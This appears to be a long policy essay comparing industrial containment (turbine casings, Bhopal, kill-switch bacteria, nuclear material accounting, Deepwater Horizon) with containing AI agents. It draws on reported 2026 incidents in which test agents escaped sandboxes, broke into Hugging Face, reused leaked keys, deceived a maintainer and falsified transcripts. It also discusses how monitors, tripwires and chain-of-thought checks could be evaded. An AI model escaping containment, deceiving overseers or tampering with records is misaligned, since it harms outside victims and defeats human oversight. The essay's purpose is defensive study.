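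There had been warnings before Flight 232 that an airliner could lose several hydraulic systems at once. In 1973, debris from an engine damaged two of the three hydraulic systems on another DC-10. In 1981, a Lockheed airliner lost three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all four after a bulkhead burst, and it crashed. The rule on rotor failures already existed before Flight 232, but the NTSB pointed out in 1982 that there was no published guidance on how to comply with it. The FAA didn't issue its advisory document until 1988, long after it had certified the DC-10.

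The accident led to changes in both engines and aircraft. The FAA ordered closer inspection of similar discs, and inspectors found a second one with a flaw. Engineers stopped assuming that new discs were perfect and began designing them to tolerate hidden defects. Every DC-10 received hydraulic fuses, which seal off a broken section of pipe so that some fluid remains. The NTSB later noted that these fuses protect the system only against damage in the tail. The FAA also revised its guidance, partly because the damage to Flight 232 had not matched the old predictions of where fragments would go.

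An ordinary sandbox should stop an agent's clumsy escape attempt, much as an engine casing can hold a broken blade. A very capable agent, or many agents that share their discoveries, may be more like a burst disc, which the casing can't hold. Developers can still limit what such agents reach by keeping the stored weights, logs and shutdown controls on systems that a compromised test environment can't contact.

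A metal fragment flies roughly straight and stops within moments, yet investigators found that even fragments did not quite follow the predicted path. An AI agent can change direction and come back, so a developer that plans only for the escape routes it has predicted should expect larger errors.

### What AI developers do today

Engineers working on reactors, laboratories and aircraft all set a tolerated level of failure and measure against it, test the barrier itself, and put protection outside the barrier, though to differing degrees. The first practice fits laboratories least well, because they limit what a filter may let through but have no acceptable number of escaped viruses.

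Anthropic and AISI have begun to measure how often agents take harmful or unsanctioned actions in tests. But the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not specify how often agents may cross a boundary before work has to stop, so no measured rate counts as a failed test. A developer could set a limit, for instance that no more than one in 1,000 staged trials may end with an agent escaping without triggering an alert within 30 minutes.

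Some people would object that a published limit gives permission to leak. They would be right about stolen weights, since one complete copy is already too many. But a limit of zero on agents' attempts and effects is impossible to verify, because even a long series of clean trials shows only that the rate is low.

Developers have made the most progress on testing barriers, notably through OpenAI's continuous attacks on its own boundaries. The nuclear rules suggest three refinements:

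- Test the environment as staff left it, without tidying up first.
- Test it at the pressure of an accident, which for AI means a highly capable model without its safeguards, on tasks hard enough to get it stuck.
- Test it again after every major change.

A test at full pressure might have let OpenAI find the rebuilt package store's remaining route to the internet before its agents did.

Protection outside the barrier is the weakest of the three. In 2026 it came mostly from the people affected, such as Hugging Face's staff and the maintainer who rejected code from AISI's agent. The developers had arranged none of this, and they revoked credentials and warned some of those affected only after the event.

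Aviation also had to decide who should supply the information needed to design protection outside the engine. The NTSB warned that an engine maker might underestimate the damage from a failure because it wanted to sell engines, and that the aircraft maker might lack the data to check. It wanted the FAA to require engine makers to provide the size and energy of the fragments from a failure. An AI developer could likewise tell the companies that host code, data and software packages what its newest models can do, how fast they work and what traces they leave. Those companies could then prepare for an agent they will never get to test.

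## Making what gets out less dangerous

Casings, filters and warnings to outside companies all leave the hazard itself unchanged. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wanted designers to reduce the hazard first. In 1977, as a senior safety adviser at ICI, he gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". Engineers now call his approach inherent safety.

### Four ways to reduce a hazard

Kletz was thinking of a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. The plant converted only 6% of the hydrocarbon fed into it and recycled the rest, so it held a great deal of flammable liquid. Kletz recalled in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that few people asked afterwards whether the plant could have held less.

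The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists the four means that chemical engineers now use. Some of the examples here come from Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*:

- Hold less: keep the smallest quantity of dangerous material that the process can work with.
- Substitute: use something safer. A waterworks can adjust acidity with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Any excess carbon dioxide fails to dissolve, so nobody can overdose the water.
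- Moderate: dilute or cool the material, or put the plant far from people.
- Simplify: remove parts that can fail. A tank of translucent plastic shows how full it is and may need no gauge.

Inherent safety means removing or reducing the hazard itself. Even a barrier that works without power or an operator can fail. Fire insulation, for example, can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A plant that contains nothing that burns doesn't need fire insulation. Reducing the hazard also limits the worst case, because a plant cannot release more than it holds, however many barriers fail.

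### The tank at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Methyl isocyanate is a highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. It should have been kept at or below 0 °C, but the refrigeration equipment was in use elsewhere in the plant. Pressure rose until a safety valve opened. The scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was not running, the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service, and the emergency water curtain was too small for such a release. According to the National Research Council, more than 40 tons escaped into the surrounding community and reportedly killed nearly 3,800 people immediately. Many thousands more suffered lasting illness or died early.

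All of those barriers mattered, but Kletz asked why the tank was there. The plant made methyl isocyanate in one step and used it up in another, so storing it was "convenient but nonessential". According to Chemical Processing, if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Even ten kilograms would have been 1/4,000 of the amount that escaped.

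Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of such chemicals. A plant in Texas used up its methyl isocyanate moments after making it. But a plant in Institute, West Virginia, later owned by Bayer, kept storing large quantities. In 2008 an explosion there threw debris against the shield around a storage tank, though the tank survived.

Bayer had looked at alternatives, and none was better in every respect. The National Research Council found that making the chemical only as needed would have removed the risk of a catastrophic release, but it would have required a major redesign and yielded a less pure product. Bayer's existing process also produced much less wastewater. Smaller stocks can also mean more deliveries, which moves some of the risk to towns along the route. Such changes are easiest to make before the plant is built.

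### Bacteria that cannot live outside

Biologists have tried to build limits into hazardous organisms themselves. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to resume certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work could go ahead behind suitable barriers, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

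Some of the barriers were physical, such as the sealed rooms and filtered air that biosafety levels now prescribe. The biological barriers were bacteria that could not survive in nature and carriers of the added DNA that could grow only in particular hosts. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered to engineer a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

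His strain, chi-1776, could grow only if researchers supplied it with diaminopimelic acid and either thymine or thymidine, as *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* describes. Diaminopimelic acid is a building block of the bacterial cell wall, and a mammal's body and diet do not provide it. Without it, a cell bursts when it tries to divide. This protection works even if nobody notices the bacteria have got out.

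The Asilomar statement required researchers to "rigorously test" weakened strains before relying on them, and later work shows why. Cuenca, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization*, gave germ-free mice about 40 billion bacteria that needed diaminopimelic acid. In one cage, a mutant that no longer needed it appeared and colonised all four mice. Bacteria that also depended fully on a second cell-wall component disappeared from every mouse within four days. The researchers had to delete an extra gene to make the bacteria fully dependent on this component, because a design that worked in a laboratory strain did not fully work in one better adapted to the gut.

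Modern kill switches make the cell poison itself. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (Bisson, 2025) discusses Lamb and colleagues' test of one in yeast. A little camphor keeps a toxin gene switched off, and without it the cell produces the toxin and dies. Some cells survived without camphor because mutations had damaged the switch or changed another part of the genome that it relied on. Extra copies of the switch reduced escapes but did not end them. In some cells, there was a common-cause failure in which a mutation broke one copy and DNA repair then replaced the working copy with the broken one.

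Mutation is hard to guard against because every cell with a working kill switch dies, so even a single cell with a broken switch can grow without competition from the others and start a new population.

| Design | Escape rate |
|---|---|
| Bacterium that needs an artificial amino acid | 1.4 per 100,000 cell divisions |
| 18 strains that need the drug theophylline | 1.8 to 29 per million cells, mostly at the limit of what the test could detect |
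| Several strategies combined | As low as 1 in 10 billion |
| NIH guideline | Below 1 in 100 million |

The first two rows come from *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* and *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, and the others come from Bisson. In a litre of culture containing a trillion cells, a strain that just met the guideline would still produce about 10,000 escapers, and the best combined design would produce about 100.

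These escape rates are not strictly comparable. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* states that researchers have no standard way to measure escape. Lamb and colleagues doubt the guideline itself, because the measured rate depends on how long researchers wait for mutants to appear. *Biocontainment of Genetically Engineered Algae* states that most tests count colonies on laboratory plates, while an escaped cell might find the molecule it needs in nature.

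Curtiss came to consider experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* harmless and called for looser rules on them, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Asilomar statement had allowed for such changes by asking for stricter protection at first and regular reassessment.

### Models without dangerous knowledge

One way to make a leaked AI model less dangerous is to leave dangerous material out of its training data. In 2025, researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. The filtering also remained largely effective when the researchers retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous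 information that someone supplied in a prompt. They were also small by 2026 standards, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. It is cheaper than training a new model, but much less secure. In 2024, several research groups found that brief retraining could restore much of the knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed, which suggests that it had only been suppressed. The low escape rates of organisms give little reassurance about models, because a bacterium regains a lost ability by chance, whereas a thief can retrain a stolen model on purpose.

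Neither method would have helped much with the failures of 2026, which involved breaking into computers. A filter can remove documents about a particular biological virus without much harm to a model's general usefulness. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so a developer that removed that knowledge would no longer have a good coding agent.

### Weights that run only on authorised hardware

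A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that they depend on a key, much as the bacterium Chi-1776 depended on nutrients from the laboratory. The developer releases the key only to processors that prove they are genuine and are running approved software, so a thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it.

Much of the technology for protecting model weights is on sale. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, was the company's first AI processor able to run a model in a protected area that the owner of the surrounding computer cannot read. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such areas, and developers publish little about how much of their work runs inside them. Developers also have to change their models constantly during research, which is harder if few people and programs can read the weights.

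The protection also disappears if anyone obtains one unencrypted copy, because copies of it will run anywhere. *Appendix I* of the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA calls for minimising two kinds of escape: survival outside the laboratory, and transfer of the added DNA to another host. Binding weights to hardware addresses the first, while distillation resembles the second because it passes a model's abilities to another model without moving the weights. Hardware binding does not stop an agent that attacks outside computers while running on authorised hardware, as happened at Hugging Face.

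### A cap on outgoing data

Kletz suggested that some plants could replace a large reaction vessel with a long thin tube. The tube's width limits how fast it can leak, and closing a valve stops the leak. A cap on outgoing data, like Anthropic's, similarly limits how fast a model's weights can leak.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so the file is 2,000 gigabytes. The developer caps all traffic leaving the research cluster at 20 gigabytes a day.

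| Situation | Time for the file to leave |
|---|---|
| No cap, on a line carrying 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| Cap of 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| Same cap, with 18 gigabytes a day taken up by ordinary work | 1,000 days |
| Same cap as the second row, but a less precise copy a quarter of the size | 25 days |

The developer should plan around the last row, because a thief may accept a slightly worse model. The cap still leaves plenty of room for research, since 20 gigabytes is about five billion tokens of text. A busy commercial service needs a higher cap. If it sends out 400 gigabytes a day under a cap of 600, a thief could use the remaining 200 gigabytes a day to take the full file in ten days.

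How long it takes to copy a model out depends on its file size as much as on the cap on outbound data. A model with eight billion weights takes up only 16 gigabytes, so someone could copy it out within a day. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

A software cap on data transfer is also a barrier that an intruder might remove. A line that physically carries no more than 2 megabits a second, about the speed of early home broadband, can move about 22 gigabytes a day, and no command can raise that limit. This is closer to what Kletz meant by inherent safety, provided the cluster has no other line.

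### Keys that expire

Letting valid credentials accumulate is also dangerous. Suppose a developer starts 1,000 test runs a day and gives each its own key. About 90,000 keys will be valid at any moment if each lasts 90 days, compared with about 42 if each lasts an hour.

Giving agents keys that expire when their run ends is one of the easiest measures to adopt, because cloud providers already offer keys that expire within an hour. Some of the agents that seized OpenAI's research computers in July 2026 used keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. Those keys would have been useless if they had expired when the earlier agents' runs ended. Expiry does not help if an agent takes over the server that issues the keys or finds other people's credentials, as happened at Hugging Face.

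### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues, who also proposed the grades of loss of control, offer a framework for limiting what an AI system can reach. They point out that researchers do not agree on which abilities would let a system cause a loss of control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. Their framework therefore concentrates on three things outside the model:

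- The deployment context is the system's task together with its setting. In the military, transcribing archives is a very different matter from selecting targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account.
- Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with them. It might be able to read a social media site but not to post there.

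An operator first decides whether the context is high-stakes, which arguably includes military uses, critical infrastructure and AI research, and considers how a failure could spread to connected systems. It should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. For each affordance, meaning each way the system can act on the world, the operator asks whether the task needs it and what else it makes possible. The operator then cuts permissions to the minimum and plans for the possibility that a capable system will persuade users to grant more. It repeats the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

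Stix and colleagues call this approach "immediately operationalizable" and say it needs no complex or costly technology. That is fair for the simplest steps, since any developer can disconnect a tool an agent does not need. Working out every action a tool makes possible is much harder. For example, developers would need a proper hazard analysis to find that a package store can be used to post and read messages.

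Permissions also have to be enforced by technical controls, not just stated in instructions. No technical control limited AISI's agents to the downloads they were authorised to make. Software that blocked everything except downloads from approved addresses would have enforced that limit, but it would also have made the test less realistic.

The paper describes two longer-term problems. Restrictions make a system less useful, so competition will push operators to relax them. Much more capable systems may also persuade people to lift the restrictions, or find ways around them.

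### What a weaker system costs

Testing a weakened version of a developer's most capable model does not show what the full version would do if it were stolen. Developers also need strong models for defence. OpenAI, for example, uses its own models to look for gaps in its boundaries. Developers therefore have to keep some dangerous models, just as a laboratory that studies a virus has to keep samples of it.

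Safer designs can also be slow to spread even when they save money. Kletz described a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and held much less of the dangerous liquid. Few companies bought it, because distillation equipment was a small part of a project's total cost and managers did not want to risk delays by trying something new. AI developers have even less incentive to adopt a safer model if it is also less capable.

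Developers can make escapes less dangerous by using their strongest model only where they need it. A weaker model is often good enough for checking that a test environment works or trying out a new monitoring tool. If a developer could use a weaker model for 90,000 of its 100,000 runs, the strongest model would have 10,000 chances to find a way out instead of 100,000.

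## Detecting a release

Detection delay is the time between a release and the system's owner recognising it. Until then, nobody revokes credentials, warns victims or stops the run, however well the developer has prepared.

### How long OpenAI took

The dates in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident lead to several different figures for how long detection took, depending on which events are used as the start and end.

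| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | An internal team sees forbidden internet access, at about the same time | About 0 days |
| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | Responders trace an alert to a run that is misusing the package store, 27 June | 32 days |
| Agents first reach the internet, 26 May | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, 20 July | 55 days |
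| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert, 19 July | 11 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 9 days |

The figures of zero and 55 days describe the same release but are based on different definitions of detection. If noticing something counts as detection even when nobody escalates it, OpenAI detected the release almost at once. If detection means that somebody with the power to stop the agents understands what they have done outside, it took nearly eight weeks. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* uses the stricter definition and puts the delay at about two months.

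A developer needs to know both the time it took to notice signs of a release, which tests its instruments, and the time it took to recognise them as a release, which tests the organisation. Only the time to recognise, the longer of the two, shows how long the agents were free to act, so a company that published only the time to notice would understate the problem.

Failed attempts could have warned OpenAI before either release. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, 18 days before others succeeded. After staff rebuilt the store in July, three more attempts failed about 35 hours before one worked.

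Delays elsewhere were also long. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal, and that Google took about four months to confirm its model's break-ins. Only the 72 days are clearly a detection delay, because the other two periods may include weeks in which the company already knew about the incident.

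Developers can't count on the victims to notice either. According to Tewari's *Agentic AI*, India's computer emergency agency revealed in October 2026 that AI agents under test had read confidential records at several Indian organisations. The organisations found out only because the AI companies disclosed it.

Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the harm happens. Tewari also relays TrustedSec founder Dave Kennedy's account of an attack in which AI agents stole a client's data and locked its entire file system in 14 minutes. The client noticed about four and a half hours later. An alert after one hour would have been too late to prevent that harm, but it would have left time to stop the agents at Hugging Face, because those agents needed nearly 13 hours.

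### How nuclear plants find missing material

A plant that handles plutonium can lose some without setting off any alarm, for example if a worker carries out a little at a time. Operators therefore keep accounts, and inspectors from the IAEA check them. At the end of each period the operator measures the stock and calculates the material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

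Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 38 kg and then measures 101.2 kg. It should have 102 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

A shortfall in a plant's material balance may not be a theft, because scales and chemical samples are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. If these errors give the balance a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, an alarm set at about 0.8 kg will go off in 5% of periods in which nothing is missing, and a loss has to reach about 1.6 kg before the plant has a 95% chance of catching it. A thief who takes 0.5 kg a month will usually stay below the alarm, but the monthly balances will tend to show a shortfall, and over a year that pattern becomes hard to explain as chance.

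Nuclear material accounting gets worse at detecting losses as plants get larger. A plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

The IAEA sets a timeliness goal for each kind of nuclear material, which is how soon inspectors should be able to detect a loss. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. They roughly follow the time somebody would need to turn the material into a weapon.

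Records of how much material a plant holds can also reveal an accident. In 2005 staff at Thorp, a plant at Sellafield in England that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel, discovered that about 83,000 litres of acid containing dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe over eight or nine months. Instruments had shown signs of the leak, but staff did not act on them and sent in a camera only after the records showed that material was missing. A steel-lined cell had caught the liquid, so the leak hurt nobody.

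### A set of accounts for AI

An AI developer could keep similar accounts for four things:

| What the developer counts | What it compares | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Registered copies against the files actually in storage | Somebody has made an extra copy |
| Running agents | Approved runs against programs that are using the model | An intruder or another agent has started one |
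| Computing use | Processor time supplied against approved work and idle time | Hidden work |
| Credentials | Keys issued and still valid against keys in use | A stolen or forged key |

Weights are the hardest to account for, because copying them leaves the original in place. The developer therefore has to record every time somebody reads the file and measure how much data leaves the building.

Tracking computing use is closer to tracking plutonium because the measurements are imprecise. A cluster of 10,000 processors supplies 240,000 processor-hours a day. If approved jobs used 228,000 and the processors stood idle for 9,600, 2,400 are unaccounted for. That is 1% of the total, which might be within the meters' margin of error, but it is equivalent to 100 processors running all day.

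Credentials are the easiest to check, and OpenAI's report suggests how much time checking accounts could save. Agents created two administrator accounts on the package store nine days before responders found evidence of one. Comparing the store's accounts with a list of approved administrators every day would have found both within a day. Responders had 22 such accounts to remove when they cleaned up on 20 July.

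The contents of the store would have stood out too. Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the section that agents used as their main message board in July. It held about 20 million entries, about 1.2 million of them belonging to messages and shared files. After a first look at the rest, they thought less than 5% came from ordinary use of the store.

Keeping records of keys and computing power would not have caught everything. The agents set up their first message board in May with a credential that OpenAI had given them, so a check of the keys would have found no discrepancy. AISI's agent needed no extra key or computing power to deceive a software maintainer.

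A developer could set its own timeliness goals based on how quickly harm could occur. If a cap on outgoing data means a thief would need at least 25 days to copy the weights, a weekly check of outgoing traffic may be enough. At Hugging Face, even a daily check would have been too slow for credentials.

### Instruments an agent cannot reach

Records are of little use if the agent can alter them. Agents falsified about 7% of transcripts in the July incident, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering their records to fool the scorer.

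All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. That is only partly reassuring, because more skilful ones would have been harder to find, and the investigators' automated search had missed some cases they already knew about. OpenAI saw no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read, which suggests that those logs were separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

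An instrument is independent if the system it measures can't change what it records. A network meter that the agent can't contact is independent, as is a log kept by the company the agent is attacking, but a log produced by the agent's own container is not. Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the intruders. In a TechRadar article, a co-founder of a security company recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. The article also criticises guidance that three US government agencies published in October 2026 for leaving out records of who used which credential. The guidance lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network.

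A monitoring tool can also lose its independence during an incident. OpenAI's tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had obtained a large set of stored secrets, including credentials for the tool. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to disable the tool with these credentials, but if the alert had been slower, the agents might have been able to disable the tool first.

Operators also need an independent check that a stop order has worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose screen shows that it has stopped while a second agent keeps issuing orders through another service. The light that misled operators at Three Mile Island similarly showed only that the control system had signalled the relief valve to close.

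### Seven warning indicators

Records of keys and traffic show a release only once it has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted earlier signs, and in February 2026 it adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. An "indicator" in this method is a behaviour that would suggest trouble, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The institute proposed seven indicators of loss of control:

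- Scheming: the system covertly pursues goals of its own while it appears to behave as intended.
- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people or situations, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: it systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving things out.
- Self-preserving behaviour: it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed.
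- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues a goal that worked in training but does harm in a new situation.
- Model and behaviour drift: its good behaviour gradually wears away while it is in use.

The institute drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, interviews, and two crisis exercises. It found published indications of all seven, many of them from controlled experiments.

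Its warning levels are harder to apply. Level 1 covers indications seen only in research or testing, while level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face incident arose in a test, which points to level 1. But the agents worked together to get round human control, falsified records and took credentials, and The New Indian Express reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Those facts point to level 4. Anyone using the scale to decide when to act would first have to settle which criterion takes priority.

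Counting incidents can also hide an increase in their severity. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

Verma, a co-author of the institute's paper, warned in December 2026 that detection was lagging behind capability. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues similarly expect a gap to open in defenders' ability to detect attacks by AI agents. The Indian cases support this view. OpenAI's case supports it less directly, because people there noticed signs in May, June and early July but did not understand what they meant, and better sensors alone would not have helped with that.

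### What OpenAI's other monitoring would have caught

OpenAI later found that the classifiers it left out of its hacking test would have flagged the test's high-risk output as unsafe. This is weak evidence that they could detect an escape, because the agents were assigned to write attacks and a classifier might also flag an agent that was following instructions.

A more relevant protection is a second model that reviews an agent's actions when they need special permission. In OpenAI's early experiments on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

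OpenAI puts most weight on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Before the incident, the company monitored some reasoning, but concentrated on agents that helped its staff write code. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have cut the delay after 8 July from 11 days to about two. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, so the designers knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed the result.

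The method works only if models write down what they are doing. OpenAI found its models "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception, and saw little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. They are not sure why, but suggest that the agents may not have learned to hide it because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. If so, the method is reliable only while developers avoid such training. A developer that punished models for suspicious reasoning might teach them to leave it out.

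### False alarms and automatic shutdown

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer starts 100,000 runs, one in 10,000 involves a release, and the detector catches 99% of releases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It would correctly flag about 10 runs and wrongly flag about 1,000.

1. There are 10 releases, and the detector catches about 9.9 of them.
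2. There are 99,990 harmless runs, and it flags about 1,000 of them.
3. Of roughly 1,010 alarms, about 10 are real, or 1%.

In general, if *r* is the share of runs with a release, *s* the share of releases the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless runs it flags, then:

*chance that an alarm is real = sr / (sr + f(1 − r))*

If staff spend half an hour on each alarm, they will need about 500 hours to find ten releases. They may also stop looking carefully after the first few hundred false alarms.

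Whether automatic shutdown is worthwhile despite false alarms depends on what the alarm shuts down. Pausing only the flagged run would interrupt about 1% of all runs. That is worth doing if an unchecked release would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, which seems likely for a model that can break into other companies' systems. Stopping the whole cluster at every alarm would cause about 1,000 stoppages, and managers would soon disable the automatic shutdown.

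The developer could wait for two detectors to agree before a wider shutdown. If the second is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about ten harmless runs and 9.8 of the ten releases will set off both, so about half of the double alarms would be real. Two detectors that read the same log would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on the type of test. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. At that rate, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and the developer could safely let it stop a whole batch of runs. A single rule for every workload would be either too weak for hacking tests or too disruptive for everything else.

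OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends a test if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* cites a Reuters report that the company told lawmakers about such plans. OpenAI's report does not give a false-alarm rate for its monitors, and outsiders would need one to judge how much the company can safely automate.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception, commonly a fake password left where no legitimate task would need it. If only one harmless run in a million touches the password, a batch of 100,000 runs has about a 10% chance of producing a false alarm. Even if the tripwire catches only half of the ten releases, about 98% of its alarms will be real, which is accurate enough to stop a cluster without waiting for anyone. But an agent that suspects a trap can leave the password alone.

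## Planning the response before a release

An alarm saves time only if the people who receive it know what they are allowed to do and whom to call. Nuclear and chemical operators have to decide this before they start work. Oil companies had left too much of it undecided before their worst offshore spill.

### Alert levels and planning zones at reactors

American nuclear plants have two emergency planning zones. In the first, which extends about 10 miles (16 km) from the plant, authorities plan how to shelter or evacuate people whom a radioactive cloud could reach directly. In the second, which extends about 50 miles (80 km), they plan how to keep contaminated milk and crops off the market. At Three Mile Island in 1979, local evacuation plans covered only about five miles, and officials had to draft plans for 10 and 20 miles during the accident.

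Nuclear plants also use four alert levels, from "unusual event" to "general emergency". The upper three depend largely on the state of three barriers: the metal tubes that hold the fuel, the vessel and pipes of the cooling system, and the containment building.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Alert | The plant has lost, or may lose, the fuel tubes or the cooling system |
| Site area emergency | The plant has lost, or may lose, any two barriers |
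| General emergency | The plant has lost two barriers and has lost, or may lose, the third |

A nuclear plant can declare its highest emergency level before any radioactive material has escaped. Staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show a condition that requires one, and 15 more to notify state and local authorities. The shift manager on duty declares the emergency and doesn't need anyone's permission. Every two years the plant and the surrounding authorities rehearse a serious accident while federal inspectors watch.

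A similar scale would have helped OpenAI on 27 June 2026. Its responders knew that agents had got round the separation between test runs and were using the package store to reach other machines. They could see that two barriers had failed without judging the agents' motives or waiting for a victim. Under the reactor rule, two failed barriers would have put the incident at the second-highest level, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

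### Off-site plans under the Seveso rules

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over nearby towns. Authorities did not begin to evacuate residents until 16 days later. The European rules that followed, now in their third version, set requirements for a site based on how much of a dangerous substance it holds. The stricter tier starts at 200 tonnes for ammonia, but at only 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal.

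The operator of a stricter-tier site writes an internal emergency plan that names the people who can start emergency procedures, the person in charge on site and the person who deals with the authorities. The operator also gives the local authority the information it needs to write an external plan for the surrounding area. The operator and the authority must test both plans at least every three years. Neighbours receive instructions without having to ask for them.

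These rules require planning because of what a site holds, even if nothing has ever gone wrong there. A similar rule for AI might require an external plan from any developer whose model can break into other companies' systems. Deciding who counts as a neighbour would be the hard part, because an agent with internet access can reach a company on another continent as easily as one next door.

### The cap that was not ready

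On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed about 1,500 metres down, failed to seal the well. BP, which owned most of the well, had no other device ready to close it. Engineers lowered a large steel dome over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. Pumping heavy mud into the well also failed. On 15 July they stopped the flow with a capping stack, a set of valves that they had designed and built during the spill. By the US government's estimate, nearly five million barrels of oil had flowed out of the well.

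BP had a response plan that the regulator had approved. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf, where none live, and its contacts included a scientist who had died several years earlier. A single serious exercise would probably have exposed both mistakes.

Oil companies now have capping stacks ready on the coast, and the US regulator requires a company to show that it has access to one before it drills in deep water. In a 2012 exercise, the regulator had the industry lower a stack to the seabed.

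No device can close a leak of model weights in this way. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a tool that stops every run of a given kind at once. OpenAI was still building one in August 2026.

### What OpenAI did after the alarm

OpenAI's chronology shows that responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert and before they knew of any link to Hugging Face.

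| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere, removed agents' access to the package store, and at first denied all outgoing traffic from the research containers |
| From 20 July | Wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, with its database and storage |
| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work on the research model's family, and locked down the weights |
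| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more saved version from the same family |
| August | Paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run |
| Late September | Paused frontier training again, until 1 October |

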